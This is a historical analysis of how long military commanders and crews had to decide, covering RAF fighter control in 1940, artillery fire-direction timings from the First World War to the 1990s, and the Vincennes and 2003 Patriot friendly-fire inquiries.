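How long all this took is uncertain. The usual figure is up to four minutes. A contributor to an online forum thread, *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain*, attributes it to unidentified official reports. The contributor calls the delay disastrous because a raid at 175 miles an hour covers thirteen miles in four minutes (the correct distance is nearer twelve), while a good pilot could see enemy aircraft at most three miles away.

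This delay would be disastrous only if the controllers ignored it. A controller who knows that every plot is four minutes old can direct the fighters twelve miles ahead of it, and will be about right if the bombers fly straight. If the delay varies between one and four minutes, he may be almost nine miles out, and a turn makes the error worse. The delay was also limited to radar tracks. Once a raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps, made up of volunteers with telephones, tracked it and reported to sectors and groups through its own centres, bypassing the filter room.

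Dowding's account of the filter room does not include a figure for the delay. His successor, Sholto Douglas, began splitting the room up among the groups at the end of 1940. In a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1948), Douglas writes that the telephone work lasted until September 1941. He says the growth of the groups and sectors made the change possible, and that the change fitted a decision to let groups issue air raid warnings. He does not mention a four-minute delay there, so the change is poor evidence for one. The figure is plausible, but it still has no identifiable source.

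### Dividing the decision

Dowding thought it "quite impossible" to control the fighting from his own headquarters, and believed that even group commanders would be too busy to deal with individual interceptions. He divided the work among levels of command.

| Level | What it decided |
|---|---|
| Command | Whether a formation was hostile, and which group should meet it if there was doubt |
| Group | Which sector should meet the raid, and with how many fighters |
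| Sector | Which units to send, and what course they should fly |
| Leader in the air | How to attack, once he saw the enemy |

Dividing the work let the defence deal with more raids at once, though it did not necessarily make any single interception faster, since each handover could add a delay. If identifying a raid took 2 minutes, choosing a sector another 2, and guiding the fighters 15, one person doing everything could handle about three raids an hour. With separate people at each level, a raid would still take 19 minutes, but the seven sectors of No. 11 Group, which defended London and the south-east, could together handle 28 an hour if each guided one interception at a time. The levels above could keep up with that rate.

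Command, group and sector also saved time by seeing the same information. According to Dowding, direct telephone lines took each radar track to all three simultaneously, so a sector controller could study a raid while the group was still deciding who should meet it. The historian Derek Wood, in a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), describes a slightly different route in which groups passed the tracks on to their sectors, which would have added a relay. Dowding's version carries more weight because he ran the system and wrote a year after the battle, though practice may have varied.

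Fighter Command also saved time by preparing the squadrons in advance. Dowding lists three states for those on call: "available" meant 20 minutes, "readiness" 5 and "stand-by" 2. These are standards that squadrons had to meet, not measured times. The order itself, "scramble", takes about a second to say. By the time a controller gave it, someone had already decided how quickly the pilots could obey, and keeping them at shorter notice had tired them.

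In the public warning system, the time to decide was closer to fixed. When a raid was within 20 minutes' flying time of a district, the warning officer sent a "yellow" message to the police and fire stations. If the district was still under threat about five minutes later, he sent a "red", and the sirens sounded. He could give the first warning early with little disruption because it did not send anyone to a shelter, and he then had about five minutes to see whether the bombers had turned.

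### The ratio for one raid

On 13 August 1940, the first day of the main German offensive, Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, postponed the morning's attacks because of fog. Olsen (1991), in *The Battle of Britain, A Study in Command and Control*, notes the order did not reach every unit. Between 80 and 90 bombers flew on without escorts towards Eastchurch aerodrome and the harbour at Sheerness, in the Thames Estuary. The larger of their two formations flew above thick cloud and came into view about eight miles short of Eastchurch, near Whitstable, where a squadron of Spitfires from Hornchurch met it.

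To estimate a speed ratio for this raid, suppose that radar detected the bombers 80 miles from Whitstable, the average detection range Dowding gives, and that they flew at 200 miles an hour. (One of the main radar stations stood a few miles inland from the town.) Dowding puts the main German bombers' top speed at something over 250, but loaded aircraft in formation were slower. If the fighters had to meet the bombers by Whitstable, they had 24 minutes from detection.

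| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, telephone and filter | 4 | The unconfirmed upper figure |
| Choose the sector and squadron, and give the order | 2 | A guess |
| Take off | 5 | The standard for a squadron at readiness |
| Climb and fly about 37 miles from Hornchurch | 12 | An assumed average of 185 miles an hour |
| Total | 23 | |

The ratio is 24/23, or 1.04, which leaves one minute to spare. It doesn't take much to change that.

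| Assumption changed | Available | Needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 min | 23 min | 1.04 |
| Instant decision | 24 min | 21 min | 1.14 |
| Squadron at stand-by | 24 min | 20 min | 1.20 |
| No delay before the tracks arrive | 24 min | 19 min | 1.26 |
| Squadron near the coast, needing 7 minutes to climb | 24 min | 18 min | 1.33 |
| Squadron only "available" | 24 min | 38 min | 0.63 |
| Bombers at 250 mph | 19 min | 23 min | 0.83 |

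Where the squadron was based and how ready its pilots were matter more here than how quickly anyone decided. Keith Park, who commanded No. 11 Group, evidently agreed. In *German Air Attacks on England* (1940), he reported that in this phase he had to keep nearly all the squadrons at readiness on forward airfields such as Manston and Hawkinge. The Germans could bomb squadrons refuelling there, and once did.

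The real squadron arrived in time, which fits a ratio of 1 or more but hardly confirms the assumptions. The Spitfires attacked the rearmost bombers to good effect, but there were too few of them to turn back the leaders, who dropped their bombs. Poor information may have been a bigger problem than lack of time. Dowding admits that radar estimates of formation size were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred percent, and that observers could track aircraft above cloud only by sound, which was not accurate enough for interception.

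### Waiting on purpose

A quick decision could also be the wrong one. In the first weeks of the offensive, the Germans usually attacked the Kent coast to draw off the fighters, then made their main attack further west 30 to 40 minutes later. Park wrote that his main problem was to tell which attack was the diversion and to hold back enough squadrons for the other. According to Dowding, some formations turned away before the coast and came back half an hour later, as the fighters sent up to meet them were landing.

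A controller who scrambled every fighter at the first plot would have decided quickly but had none left for the main raid. By September, when attacks on London came in waves about 20 minutes apart, Park was sending six squadrons against the first wave and holding about eight for the second. He reported that 19 of the 21 squadrons sent up under this arrangement made contact, though one raid of 40 to 50 bombers still reached east London before the fighters attacked it effectively.

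On 7 September the controllers guessed the target wrong. Olsen writes that Fighter Command did not know the Germans had switched from airfields to London, and that the fighters were not in position to intercept until the bombers had dropped their bombs. The speed ratio does not capture this failure, because it is calculated as if the defenders already knew where the raid was going.

The staff also depended on their telephones. Park reported that German bombing put sector operations rooms out of action three times, and that the emergency rooms had too few telephone lines to control three squadrons normally. A shortage of lines could delay an order even when the controller decided quickly.

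### How long it took to gather a big wing

Trafford Leigh-Mallory commanded No. 12 Group, north of London, which sent squadrons south to help Park. He wanted to send them in wings of three or more because he thought large formations shot down more enemy aircraft and lost fewer of their own. Park usually sent his squadrons singly or in pairs.

They disagreed partly because they had different amounts of time. Park had to meet raids as far forward as he could, and a wing of four squadrons from two or more airfields had to gather at a rendezvous before setting off. No. 12 Group's usual task in these battles was to cover the airfields near London, so it could often build up a larger formation. Dowding preferred large formations when there was time. Over Dunkirk, where the British could choose when to arrive, he had regularly sent four squadrons together and let them form up on the way. Over London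 in September he had neither the time nor enough fighters, and he believed that the same policy in No. 11 Group would have let many more bombers through unopposed.

The RAF's *Report of Air Fighting in No. 11 Group Area* (1940), which Park wrote in November, describes something close to an experiment. During the month, the reinforcements from No. 12 Group shrank from wings of four squadrons to three and then to two. With each reduction, the wings reached their patrol lines faster and could stay there longer. Park doesn't say how many minutes they saved, and he was a party to the dispute.

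He also cites ten large formations that No. 12 Group sent into his area in late October. Nine found nothing, and the tenth destroyed one German fighter. But by then the Germans were sending only fighters, often at great height, so these sorties were a poor test of a formation meant for use against bombers. The number of victories claimed can't settle the argument either. The British claimed 185 aircraft on 15 September, about three times the number that German records later showed. Pilots in a large formation are especially likely to claim the same aircraft twice, so the big wings' claims may have been more exaggerated than those of smaller formations.

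The two men disagreed about control as well as time. Park wanted his own sectors to control any wing that entered his area. He argued that the Duxford wing would very likely have intercepted the fighter-bombers that hit North Weald in October if the controller at Hornchurch had been directing it. On his account, changing who gave the orders could have helped even without faster aircraft or quicker decisions.

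By October, even pairs of squadrons had trouble getting high enough in time. Some German fighters now carried bombs, and warnings were shorter. The Battle of Britain Memorial's *15th October 1940* quotes Park's new instructions, in which he preferred one squadron above the enemy to "a whole wing crawling up below". Dowding records that radar and observers missed many of the highest raids, or reported them too late for fighters to climb from the ground. He therefore kept patrols in the air at about 16,000 feet, ready to climb when ordered. This eased the shortage of time but gave up his system's main way of limiting flying, which was to keep fighters on the ground until they were needed.

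### Guns against the flying bomb

Anti-aircraft gunners faced a problem of seconds within each engagement. A shell might take ten seconds to reach a bomber, and at 250 miles an hour the bomber travels about 3,700 feet in that time. The gunner therefore has to aim at

$$\text{future position} = \text{present position} + \text{velocity} \times \text{time of flight}$$

The shell's time of flight depends on the aircraft's future position, so the calculation has to be repeated until the two agree. No crew could do this by hand while the aircraft moved. A *predictor*, a mechanical or electrical computer, did it continuously while its operators followed the target. The crew also had to set a fuze so that the shell would burst after the right number of seconds.

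In June 1944 Germany began to launch the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead, against London. At 350 miles an hour it covered the 50 miles from the coast to London in under nine minutes. The defenders soon had three devices that shortened the gunners' work. A new gun-laying radar could follow a target automatically once an operator selected it. An electrical predictor used the radar's measurements to work out where to aim. The *proximity fuze*, a tiny radio set in the nose of the shell, burst the shell when it passed close to the target, so nobody had to set a time for it to explode.

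People still chose which target to follow and when to open and cease fire. The most important decision came in July, when Air Marshal Roderic Hill moved the guns from the country south of London to the coast and barred fighters from flying over them. The fighters hunted over the sea in front of the guns and over the land behind them. In principle, the gunners no longer had to wonder whether an aircraft ahead was one of their own. Hill had dealt with much of the identification problem before each V-1 appeared, as Ashmore had done with his rings. This is a form of pre-delegation, and it works as long as friendly aircraft keep out of the guns' zone.

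According to the usual figures, the guns shot down 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone in the first week after the move and 74 percent in the last week of August. The gunners received new equipment, changed position and gained practice over the same few weeks, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from automation. The V-1 was also an ideal target for a predictor because it flew straight and at a nearly constant speed, whereas a pilot who saw shells bursting nearby would have turned.

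### SAGE

After the war, the U.S. Air Force automated the filter room with the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). It opened the first centre in 1958 and completed the network in the early 1960s. Radar stations sent their measurements over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into tracks and showed them on screens. SAGE made the cathode-ray map work twenty years after the RAF had given up on it.

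The computers also compared tracks with pilots' flight plans, worked out courses for interceptors, and could send them steering instructions by radio. This replaced most of the plotting and telephoning of 1940, and much of the filterer's and sector controller's calculation. Officers still judged whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile and decided whether to send a fighter or a missile against it.

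| System | What the machine took over | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Calculating where to aim | Which aircraft to engage |
| Gun-laying radar | Following the target | Which echo to follow |
| Proximity fuze | Timing the burst | When to open and cease fire |
| SAGE | Plotting, most tracking, interception courses | Whether a track was hostile, and what to send against it |

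A fighter pilot might still see that the target was an airliner. SAGE also directed the Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, which had no pilot to notice such a mistake. That made the judgement of the officers at the centre more important, even though they had less work to do. Later systems such as Aegis and Patriot raised the same problem and gave officers far less time to decide.

SAGE automated air defence because many bombers might come at once, among thousands of ordinary flights. The computers could keep up with all those tracks, and in principle the officers could then spend their time on the few that were doubtful. A single raid would have left time to think. A line of warning radars ran across the Arctic, well over a thousand miles north of the US border, and a bomber flying at 550 miles an hour would have taken more than two hours to cover that distance.

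### What the clocks recorded

The times that look most exact in these sources are usually the least like measurements. Ashmore's half minute is a round figure from a commander who was proud of the system he was describing. Dowding's two, five and twenty minutes were targets. The counters on his operations room table could not have given more precise times for a raid, because they showed only the five-minute period in which a plotter had put them down, and staff cleared them away after fifteen minutes.

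A squadron's records give more precise takeoff and landing times. From these, a historian can work out whether fighters left in time and how long they stayed up, and can estimate how much warning they had by also using the radar plots. But the records cannot show how long a controller considered a raid before ordering the squadron up.

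## Artillery response times from the First World War to the 1990s

Artillery records rarely show how long a commander deliberated either. For the big attacks of the First World War, this is because he had decided before the first gun fired.

### Barrages fired by timetable

In these attacks the guns fired a *barrage*, a belt of shellfire that moved ahead of the infantry. They shelled one line for a few minutes, then the next, typically 100 yards further on, while the soldiers followed as closely as they dared. The normal rate in 1918 was 100 yards every four minutes, according to *Artillery Methods* on British Artillery in World War 2, a detailed specialist site that cites few sources. At that rate, a 2,000-yard advance took 80 minutes. Staff officers had decided what each battery would do throughout the advance, often days beforehand.

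Infantry did not always keep to the timetable. If they started 150 yards behind the barrage and took five minutes for each 100 yards instead of the planned four, they would be 400 yards behind it after advancing 1,000 yards. Defenders would then have twenty minutes, rather than the planned six, between the barrage moving past them and the first soldiers arriving. That was plenty of time to carry a machine gun up from a dugout. An artillery observer might see the infantry falling behind, but he had no portable radio and shellfire often cut his telephone line.

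In the Second World War, even with better radios, the British could build pauses into a large barrage but could not otherwise change it once it had begun. In 1942 they allowed three hours to prepare a barrage by one regiment, 10 to 12 hours for a division and 24 hours for a corps.

A general planning a barrage had far longer to think than any air defence commander, but he had only what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. He knew the defenders' positions from earlier photographs and reports, and could not respond if they moved.

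### Locating guns by sound

The artillery also had to silence enemy guns, most of which nobody could see. The British located many of them by *sound ranging*, which the physicist Lawrence Bragg helped to develop. They placed six microphones about 1,500 metres apart in a line behind the front. When an observer near the front heard a gun, he pressed a key that started a film recorder at a central post. The film ran for 20 to 30 seconds. The staff then developed it and measured when the sound had reached each microphone.

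Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone recorded the bang a second before its neighbour, the gun was about 340 metres closer to it and lay somewhere on a known curve. Another pair of microphones gave another curve, and the gun was where the two crossed. The staff found this point with strings on a plotting board. Acoustics Today (2020) says that the artillery had the result within ten minutes. It also cites a General Staff report of March 1917, which claimed that a single good recording was usually accurate to within 50 yards and that one section had obtained 260 locations of German batteries in two months. When the wind blew towards the German lines, as it often did, the microphones sometimes picked up nothing.

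The ten minutes cover only the time from the bang to the report, not the decision to fire back or the work of the British guns. That decision could often wait, since heavy guns were slow to move and commanders liked to hold fire on known batteries until the infantry attacked. Acoustics Today recounts that three sections combined their results before the Battle of Arras in April 1917 to find a giant gun 11 miles behind the German front. It also mentions a captured order in which the Germans tried to confuse the method by forbidding any battery to fire alone, although Bragg claimed that his sections could separate almost any number of guns.

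### Who could order the guns to fire

Between the wars, radio made it practical for an observer to call for fire on whatever he happened to see. In the US Army, a battery commander had usually watched the target himself and worked out the aim for his own guns, so other batteries could not easily join in. In the early 1930s, instructors at Fort Sill, the army's artillery school in Oklahoma, moved this work to a *fire direction centre* that served a whole battalion. Its staff plotted all the batteries on one chart and could turn any observer's report into aiming data for all of them. According to Wright's *Field Artillery and the Combined Arms Team*, an army staff college monograph, the doctrine and organisation of that period had changed relatively little by the time it was written.

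A later US field manual chapter, *Delivery of Fires*, distinguishes *tactical* fire direction, which means analysing the target and choosing how to attack it, from *technical* fire direction, which means converting the request into data for the guns. Command decision time belongs to the tactical part. The technical part is arithmetic, and until the 1960s people did most of it with charts, tables and slide rules.

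The British sent their senior battery officers forward with the infantry and tanks, and an observer's message to his own battery was an order, whereas an American observer sent a request and the fire direction centre decided how to respond. British Artillery in World War 2 puts the time from the British observer's decision to the first shells leaving the guns at 90 to 120 seconds. He was supposed to need about a minute to work out the range and direction, and the battery generally took another 30 to 60 seconds. The figure is therefore partly a standard, not an average of logged missions. It also excludes command decision time, because it starts once the observer has decided.

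The observer used those first shells only to see how far off the aim was. The site estimates that, for a target engaged by a whole regiment of 24 guns in north-west Europe, he seldom needed more than four ranging rounds, perhaps 90 seconds apart. If the first was fired after two minutes and he needed all four, the regiment opened fire after about eight. A history could therefore give the response time for the same mission as two minutes or eight, depending on whether it counted to the first ranging round or to the regiment's fire.

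In 1941 Brigadier H. J. Parham devised a procedure that let one observer call in fire from several regiments by radio. In a demonstration, 144 guns fired at an unplanned target within five minutes of the call. In Italy during the war, it took 33 minutes to bring fire from 668 guns of the 1st Canadian Corps onto a target, but this was with a slow method in which all the shells had to land at a set moment, which observers tended to set generously late. The timings "are not entirely clear", according to the website that reports them.

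Any observer could request these large concentrations, but only some could order them. A battery commander usually had standing authority over his regiment's guns, and some officers had it over a division's or a corps's. Other observers had to send a request to the regiment's headquarters, which passed it upwards if the target needed more guns. Senior commanders had delegated this authority beforehand, so an authorised observer did not have to wait for their approval. Unlike a barrage fired to a timetable, this fire was ordered by someone who was usually watching the target.

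### Which army was fastest

The popular ranking of armies by artillery response time has no identifiable primary source, and the figures cited for it measure different intervals. Popular histories and wargamers often have the British and Americans responding within two or three minutes and the Germans well behind.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, 90–120 seconds | Observer decides to engage | First ranging shells leave the guns | Procedure, on a specialist site |
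| American, about 3 minutes | Call for fire | Shells land | Popular account |
| American, 6 minutes | Call for fire | 67 rounds have hit the target | One incident in autumn 1944 |
| German, 3–5 minutes | Not stated | Each extra spotting round | The writer's guess |

The three-minute American figure comes from Ferraro, on a military history site, and the six-minute incident from Globe at War. The German figure is a guess ("I'd guess") from a 2015 blog post, *artillery practices by major combatants*. It covers one correction within a mission, so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

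Even the British and American figures are hard to compare, because the gap between them depends on when timing starts. If the shells fly for 30 seconds, British ranging rounds land 2 to 2.5 minutes after the observer's decision, but only 60 to 90 seconds after the battery receives his message. The British are therefore anywhere from half a minute to two minutes faster than a three-minute American mission.

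A wargame forum thread, *would like some ww ii historical examples of fire mission delay times* (2000), shows how estimates of artillery response times are put together. A contributor lists 20 seconds for the message, 90 for the battalion's plotting, 75 for the battery's calculations, 60 for passing the data to the guns and 60 for the shells' flight. He puts the total at around four minutes, but his steps add up to just over five, or about four without the flight.

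Faster fire was also less accurate. The British often ignored wind and temperature when they aimed the first rounds, since they would correct the aim anyway. Operations research at the end of the war suggested that when they fired on calculated data without correcting it, as few as 7 percent of engagements in Europe in 1944–45 were effective. A fast response that missed might be worse than none, because there was some evidence that near misses raised the enemy's morale.

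Response time seems to have mattered most against guns that moved. In the U.S. War Department's *Observations on German Artillery Tactics* (1943), an American officer back from North Africa reports that German batteries often fired a few salvoes and left at about the time American observers had worked out their position, so the American guns shelled empty ground. This is one officer's impression, without timings, but it suggests that finding the battery was the slow step and that a faster decision to fire would not have helped much.

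### Clearance in Vietnam

In Vietnam, an American battery often had friendly patrols, villages and helicopters on every side. Before it fired, someone had to clear the mission with nearby units and make sure no aircraft was in the shells' path. Near populated areas, South Vietnamese officials often had to agree as well. These checks were meant to avoid killing friendly forces or civilians.

Clearance did not simply add its full length to the response time, because the crews could calculate and aim while they waited for permission. Roughly,

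$$\text{response time} = t_{\text{call}} + \max(t_{\text{guns}},\, t_{\text{clearance}}) + t_{\text{flight}}$$

In an invented mission, the call takes 1 minute and the shells fly for half a minute.

| Preparing the guns | Clearance | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min | None needed | 5.5 min |
| 4 min | 3 min | 5.5 min |
| 4 min | 10 min | 11.5 min |
| 1 min | 10 min | 11.5 min |
| 1 min | None needed | 2.5 min |

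Clearance delays fire only if it ends after the guns are ready, and in that case calculating faster doesn't make them fire any sooner. The same computer could therefore save three minutes on one mission and no time on the next, depending on whether the target was near a village.

Combining artillery with aircraft took more coordination. Military Assistance Command Vietnam's *Vietnam Lessons Learned No. 77* is about coordinating simultaneous fire from sources including guns, armed helicopters, jets and ships. A liaison officer could set up an air corridor so that jets could attack while the guns kept firing, but every fire direction centre then had to work out which of its shells might enter the corridor. A message from a helicopter pilot to a fighter pilot went over three radio nets. Even practised teams left gaps of two to eight minutes between the air strikes and the shelling. Armed helicopters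 that belonged to the artillery avoided most of these problems because they used the same radio net as the guns.

Commanders could instead save time by dividing the ground between artillery and aircraft. On 5 December 1965 an American battalion walked into a fortified base near Nha Mat, north of Saigon. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel George Shuffer, assigned the south to the artillery, everything east of a road to the jets and the north to the helicopters. All three could then attack for four hours without waiting for one another. This one decision replaced many small clearances, but it worked only because the battalion held a fixed position and Shuffer knew where everyone was.

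Nobody knows how many minutes clearance added on average. To measure it, clerks would have had to log when the guns were ready and when permission arrived, for many missions. After-action reports were more likely to include counts of shells, air strikes and casualties. Stories of long waits may well be true, but soldiers are more likely to remember a request that took twenty minutes than one approved while the crew was still loading. More than half the firefights ended so quickly that nobody asked for fire, so response time did not matter in them.

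Much of the shelling was not urgent. Hawkins (2013), in a dissertation based on American and Allied archives, found that before 1968 the US Army used nearly 40 percent of its artillery ammunition on "harassment and interdiction", which was unobserved fire at places where the enemy might be. Officers could choose these targets hours ahead and had time to check them, but they often did not know who was there when the shells landed. Hawkins judges the level of unobserved fire inappropriate for a counterinsurgency and attributes the army's later cuts to budget pressure. For human control, these missions are more troubling than hurried fire in support of a platoon under attack, whose observer could at least see or hear the enemy.

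### Timing a battalion

The best measurements come from exercises. In 1969 the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory began HELBAT, a series of tests in which researchers recorded the errors and times of ordinary artillery battalions as they fired. Horley argues in *Human Engineering Laboratory Battalion Artillery Tests (HELBAT)* (1972) that such tests were necessary because combat "precludes the systematic collection of performance data".

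In the first test, 53 percent of the total error came from the observer, who misjudged his own position or the target's direction and distance. In the second, every observer used ordinary methods first and then a laser rangefinder. The observers also carried out registrations, in which guns fire at a known point to find the corrections they need. A registration took an average of 14 minutes and 11.7 rounds with ordinary methods, and 9 minutes and 7.7 rounds with the laser. The laser probably saved less time than the difference between these averages, as Horley acknowledges that what observers learned with the ordinary methods made their later observations faster.

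By the end of the 1970s the researchers had average response times for three sets of equipment. *Fire for effect* is the main bombardment, which begins after the observer has corrected the aim.

| Observer's equipment | First round, fixed target | Fire for effect, fixed target | First round, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3 min | 14 min | 13 min |
| Hand-held laser | 2.5 min | 5 min | 7.5 min |
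| Laser on a tripod, sending data automatically | 1 min | 2.4 min | 1.8 min |

Against a fixed target, the best equipment saved two minutes before the first round and more than nine and a half minutes after it. Most of the saving came from knowing where the target was, so crews needed two correcting rounds instead of four to eight. Faster calculation and communication also helped, especially against moving targets, where an automatic data link was essential. The crews were on exercise and faced no enemy fire, and observers with conventional or hand-held equipment were closer to the target than those with tripods.

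The automatic system also changed what people decided. A person still had to approve the mission and assign it to a battery. After that, a computer predicted where the moving tank would be, sent aiming data to the guns and gave the command to fire once the crew had signalled that they were ready. It corrected the aim from the observer's laser readings and called for fire for effect when stored criteria were met. An officer watched on a plotter and could intervene at any time. He was on the loop for each round, in the terms used today, although someone had been in the loop for the mission. (The test tanks had crews inside, and the guns fired inert rounds.)

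In a 1976 test the system became less accurate because the observer had to press a button to transmit, and the computer had no record of how long he had waited. The researchers later added a time tag to each message. Missions in the 1979 test took longer because the crews used heavier guns at longer range, but the system was as accurate against moving targets as it had been with fully automatic transmission. As with the radar plots of 1940, delays did far less harm when their length was known.

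### TACFIRE, AFATDS and radar

The army's main artillery computer of the period was TACFIRE, the Tactical Fire Direction System. The Field Artilleryman's *TACFIRE* (1971), an army article written years before the system was in general use, predicted that a division's computer would plan an attack on 150 targets by 30 fire units in fifteen minutes, compared with several hours by hand.

For single urgent requests, however, observers in the 1976 test got a faster response by sending data straight to the battery than by going through the battalion's TACFIRE, even though only one battery was using it. An unsourced StrategyPage commentary (2003) claims that troops in some exercises ignored the computers altogether and called for fire by radio. The two accounts are consistent, since a system that helps a staff plan 150 attacks can also delay a single request by adding a step.

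TACFIRE could also automate part of the permission process. When it drew up a fire plan, it applied stored boundaries, no-fire lines and air corridors. An officer had set these limits in advance, so the computer could check a target against them almost instantly. AFATDS, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, replaced TACFIRE from the mid-1990s and shared such data across a network of workstations. The check covered only the limits already entered, so if refugees had moved into a valley that morning and nobody had entered a no-fire area for it, the computer would not flag a target there.

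The figures therefore suggest that calculation and communication became much faster, at least in exercises, while finding targets also improved. The procedures indicate that the time needed to get permission depended on the rules, but no series of timings shows how long either army's requests usually took. An authorised British observer needed no further permission, whereas a battery near a Vietnamese village might need several people's agreement.

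Radar made the commander's decision time more important in fire against enemy guns. A Firefinder radar, which researchers tried out in 1976, tracked a shell in flight and calculated where it had come from within seconds, whereas sound ranging had taken up to ten minutes. How long a commander had to check the area before firing depended on how soon the enemy battery moved. An American study of 1979 estimated that US batteries would have to move 15 to 22 times a day to survive, but could manage only three or four. A battery that moves four times a day stays about six hours in each place, so a commander could usually spend ten minutes checking the area and still hit it. A battery that fired a few salvoes and left, as German batteries did in North Africa, might be gone by then.

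## Inquiries into mistaken shoot-downs by air defence crews

When an air defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators try to establish what the person who gave the order knew and when they learned it, which artillery logs rarely show. Investigators can sometimes do this almost to the second, because some modern weapon systems record radar measurements and which buttons the operators pressed. These timelines make it possible to check whether the crews made mistakes because they had too little time.

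### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators used its data tapes to reconstruct what each console had shown. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains their chronology and comments from the senior officers who reviewed it. Times below are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

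| Time | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, and the ship's radar detects it |
| 06:49 | about 40 | The ship begins radio warnings, first on a military and then on a civilian frequency |
| 06:50 | – | Crew members hear a report of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The captain tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
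| 06:52 | 20 | He holds fire; the aircraft is climbing through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | Another American ship gives the last warning |
| 06:54:05 | 9–10 | The captain gives the order to fire |
| Seconds later | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Captain Will Rogers's decision to fire can be timed in four ways. General George Crist, the regional commander, counted 7 minutes 5 seconds from the first radar detection to the decision. Rogers heard of a possible threat only about four minutes before he decided. Crist put Rogers's "actual decision window" at less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. The first false report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

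Crist's figure of "less than a minute" is the most debatable, because Rogers had considered firing at least once before the last minute. He had been ready to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and his superiors had agreed as long as he warned it first. He held off because his crew had picked up none of the radar signals that an attacking fighter might give off. Between then and the last minute, he was mostly occupied with the Iranian gunboats his ship was fighting. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was heeling over in a tight turn at 30 knots.

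His crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of a single reply to their *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and receives a code in return. The reply contained a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but it may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. The ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's real code, which was not a military one.

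Shortly before the order, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude. According to Crist, a quick glance would have revealed the mistake. He dates the adviser's warnings to the last minute and forty seconds, which left enough time to check.

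Even with the tapes, the timing of the false reports is uncertain. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the altitude information was correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. The order came 20 seconds later. An airliner at 380 knots flies about two miles in that time, so it would have been 13 miles away, not nine or ten. If the distances are right, the captain had nearly a minute to absorb the false reports, rather than 20 seconds. The difference is at least as long as the 20 to 30 seconds that the investigators gave for this interval.

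Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the order. Crist thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft that flew at his ship and ignored warnings as hostile. If Crowe is right, the airliner needed to be positively identified. Rogers gained roughly two minutes by holding fire at 20 miles, but in that time he received a false report of a dive. In another two minutes the airliner would have passed his ship, which would have settled whether it was attacking, but a captain who believed he was facing an F-14 could hardly wait that long.

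His deadline also depended on what weapons he thought the aircraft carried. He wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for a second shot and to stay out of range of Maverick missiles. An F-14 carrying ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles to attack, which would have taken more than a minute longer. But there were reports that Iran was trying to fit its F-14s with missiles, so he could not safely count on that extra time.

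The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports Fogarty's view that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Crowe mainly blamed Iran for attacking shipping and then letting an airliner take off towards a gunfight. He listed the "compression of time" among six problems the captain could not control (the list has seven). Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe recommended against it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

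Senior naval officers have reasons to be lenient with a captain who was defending his ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* is more critical of Rogers. It reports that the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of how aggressively he handled it, and that he repeatedly lobbied for a more active role. The gunfight took up much of the attention he could have given the airliner, though it did not shorten the airliner's approach.

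### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that this mode of control suited the edge of space, but not the crowded and ambiguous lower airspace where Patriot also has to work.

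During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, shot down on the night of 22–23 March 2003. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence. A British inquiry published in 2004 reported that the crew received no IFF reply and had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

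More time would therefore probably have saved this aircraft, even if the crew had only kept watching the same screen. But waiting would have been dangerous if a real anti-radiation missile had been approaching, because it would have been aimed at the crew's radar.

Commanders responded by trying to create time for a second look. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile's position, it switched on its seeker, found an American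 F/A-18 and destroyed it.

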